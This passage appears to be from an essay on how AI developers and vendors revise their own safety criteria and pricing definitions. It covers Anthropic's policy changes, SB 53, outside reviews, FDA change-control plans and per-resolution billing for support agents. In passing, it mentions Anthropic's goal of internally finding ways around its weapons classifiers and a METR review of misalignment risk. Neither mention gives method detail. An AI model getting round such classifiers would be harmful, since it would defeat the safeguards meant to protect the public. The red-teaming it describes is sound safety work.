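- judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

These conditions give outsiders something to check, which Anthropic's general rule does not. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and they wouldn't cover a change like the one in May 2025, which had nothing to do with a competitor.

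California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds a small constraint by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a change only after it has taken effect. Anthropic also addresses such laws in a separate compliance framework, so it can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the document it uses to comply.

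### Would the proposed remedies have helped?

Notice gives the vendor time to adapt its agent, but when a developer writes its own rules, the purpose of notice is to give everyone else time to object. If Anthropic's policy had required 30 days' notice, the change of 14 May would have taken effect on 13 June. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for Opus 4, postpone the release or publicly justify an exception. The delay should apply only to changes that weaken a standard, because there is rarely a reason to delay a stricter one.

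A comment period would make use of that time, but commenters need facts, and Greenblatt didn't know how many employees the new footnote excluded. He also says such criticism takes so much time that he hasn't published some of his concerns about AI companies. A developer could help by publishing the approximate share of staff affected, which would help a thief little, and by answering the main objections in writing.

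A ban on weakening the policy while a model is under assessment would have addressed the May change most directly. Taken literally, though, the ban might prevent a large developer from ever relaxing a requirement, since such a developer nearly always has some model in testing. Judging each model by the version in force when its assessment began would be more practical. Any weaker version would then apply only to models whose assessment began later.

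People will still disagree about what counts as weakening the criteria. Version 3.0 dropped a promise but added new reports, and the July revision could be read as a clarification. An outside body should decide whether a change weakens the criteria, but none controls Anthropic's criteria yet. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the choice of external reviewers since April 2026, but it is only consulted on changes to the policy.

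Outside reviewers also depend on the access the company gives them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review for METR, though it made no redactions. Anthropic redacted much more of METR's later work on the pace of research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

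A regulator would have more power. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would require independent testing and let regulators block the training or release of a model. But such a regulator would need enough expertise to revise its own tests when they become outdated.

Anthropic already uses changelogs as a remedy. Greenblatt could criticise the footnote within days because the company had published a marked-up comparison, and he gave it credit for that. The label "minor revision" shows why readers need the full text as well as the summary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on policy changes since the previous report, so readers see the assessment and the changed criteria together.

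Anthropic's archive of past goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, goes further by preserving the original wording, so readers can compare it with the company's later claims. One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method of finding ways around its weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic says it met this goal on 6 October. In Version 3.0, Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" making its Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. It could make the same promise about its thresholds and safeguards.

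### Changes approved in advance by the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that use machine learning. Makers want to keep improving the software, but a significant change normally requires a new application. A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

According to FDA guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker can introduce those changes without applying again if they pass the agreed tests. Significant changes outside the plan generally have to go back to the FDA.

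Suppose a program identifies possible skin cancers in photographs. Its plan allows the maker to retrain it on new images if it still detects at least 92% of cancers and correctly clears at least 80% of harmless moles in a separate test set. The maker can release a new version that scores 94% and 83%, but not one that scores 95% and 76%, even though the second finds more cancers. To lower the pass mark for harmless moles to 75%, the maker has to ask the FDA.

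The scheme lets the product change while an outside authority controls the pass marks. The retailer and its vendor could copy this in their freeze record. For example, they could allow a new judge mid-year if it changed no more than two of the 100 anchor verdicts and a random audit of recent runs found no bias towards either version of the agent. Any other change would go through the amendment procedure.

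The analogy with safety policies fails in several ways. The FDA can keep a device off the market, whereas a developer that approves its own plan has only made a promise to itself. A biopsy can confirm a skin cancer, but no equally reliable test shows whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A plan also covers only changes that the maker can foresee. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A developer could still agree in advance how to replace a test, for instance by showing that the new one is at least as strict on earlier models, but it couldn't use such a plan to decide how much danger is acceptable.

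### Agents paid by result

Some vendors of customer-service agents also write the criterion that determines their pay. In 2023, Intercom, a software company, began charging 99 cents for each conversation its agent Fin resolves. Under Intercom's published definition, a conversation is resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

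Suppose a retailer has 1,000 such conversations in a month. In 300 the customer confirms the answer, in 350 the customer leaves silently, and in 350 the customer asks for a person. The retailer pays for 650 resolutions, or $643.50. If 100 of the silent customers had simply given up, $99 of that paid for failures. If the contract required confirmation, the bill would fall to $297, but the vendor would earn nothing for the 250 silent customers it had helped. Counting silence as a resolution is a reasonable compromise, as long as the retailer occasionally checks what happened to the silent customers.

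The greater risk is that the vendor later widens the definition. If it began to count a conversation as resolved when its agent passed it to the right human department, its revenue would rise although the agent had not improved. Revenue may also rise while the wording stays the same. Zendesk, a competitor of Intercom, has used a language model to assess whether its agents resolved a conversation. Under a contract that bills by such assessments, a more lenient model raises the bill, so the agreed definition has to cover the model as well as the wording.

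How much notice the vendor owes depends on the contract. A vendor generally can't change an agreed term without the customer's consent, but many online services reserve the right to revise their terms or the documents those terms link to. If a contract defines a resolution by linking to the vendor's help page, an edit to that page may change the price. The retailer should attach a dated copy of the definition to the contract instead.

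A 2019 European Union regulation on online platforms offers a useful minimum. It required platforms to give their business users at least 15 days' notice of changes to their terms, or longer if users needed more time to adapt. Users could also end the contract before the change took effect. It was written for services such as marketplaces and app stores, so it wouldn't normally cover the supplier of a refund agent.

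For a refund agent, 15 days is probably too short. The retailer would want to see a month's bill calculated under both definitions, and then have time to negotiate or find another vendor. Ninety days would allow this, with the old definition applying to every conversation that began before the change. If replacing the vendor would take longer than that, the retailer should insist that the definition stay fixed until the contract ends.
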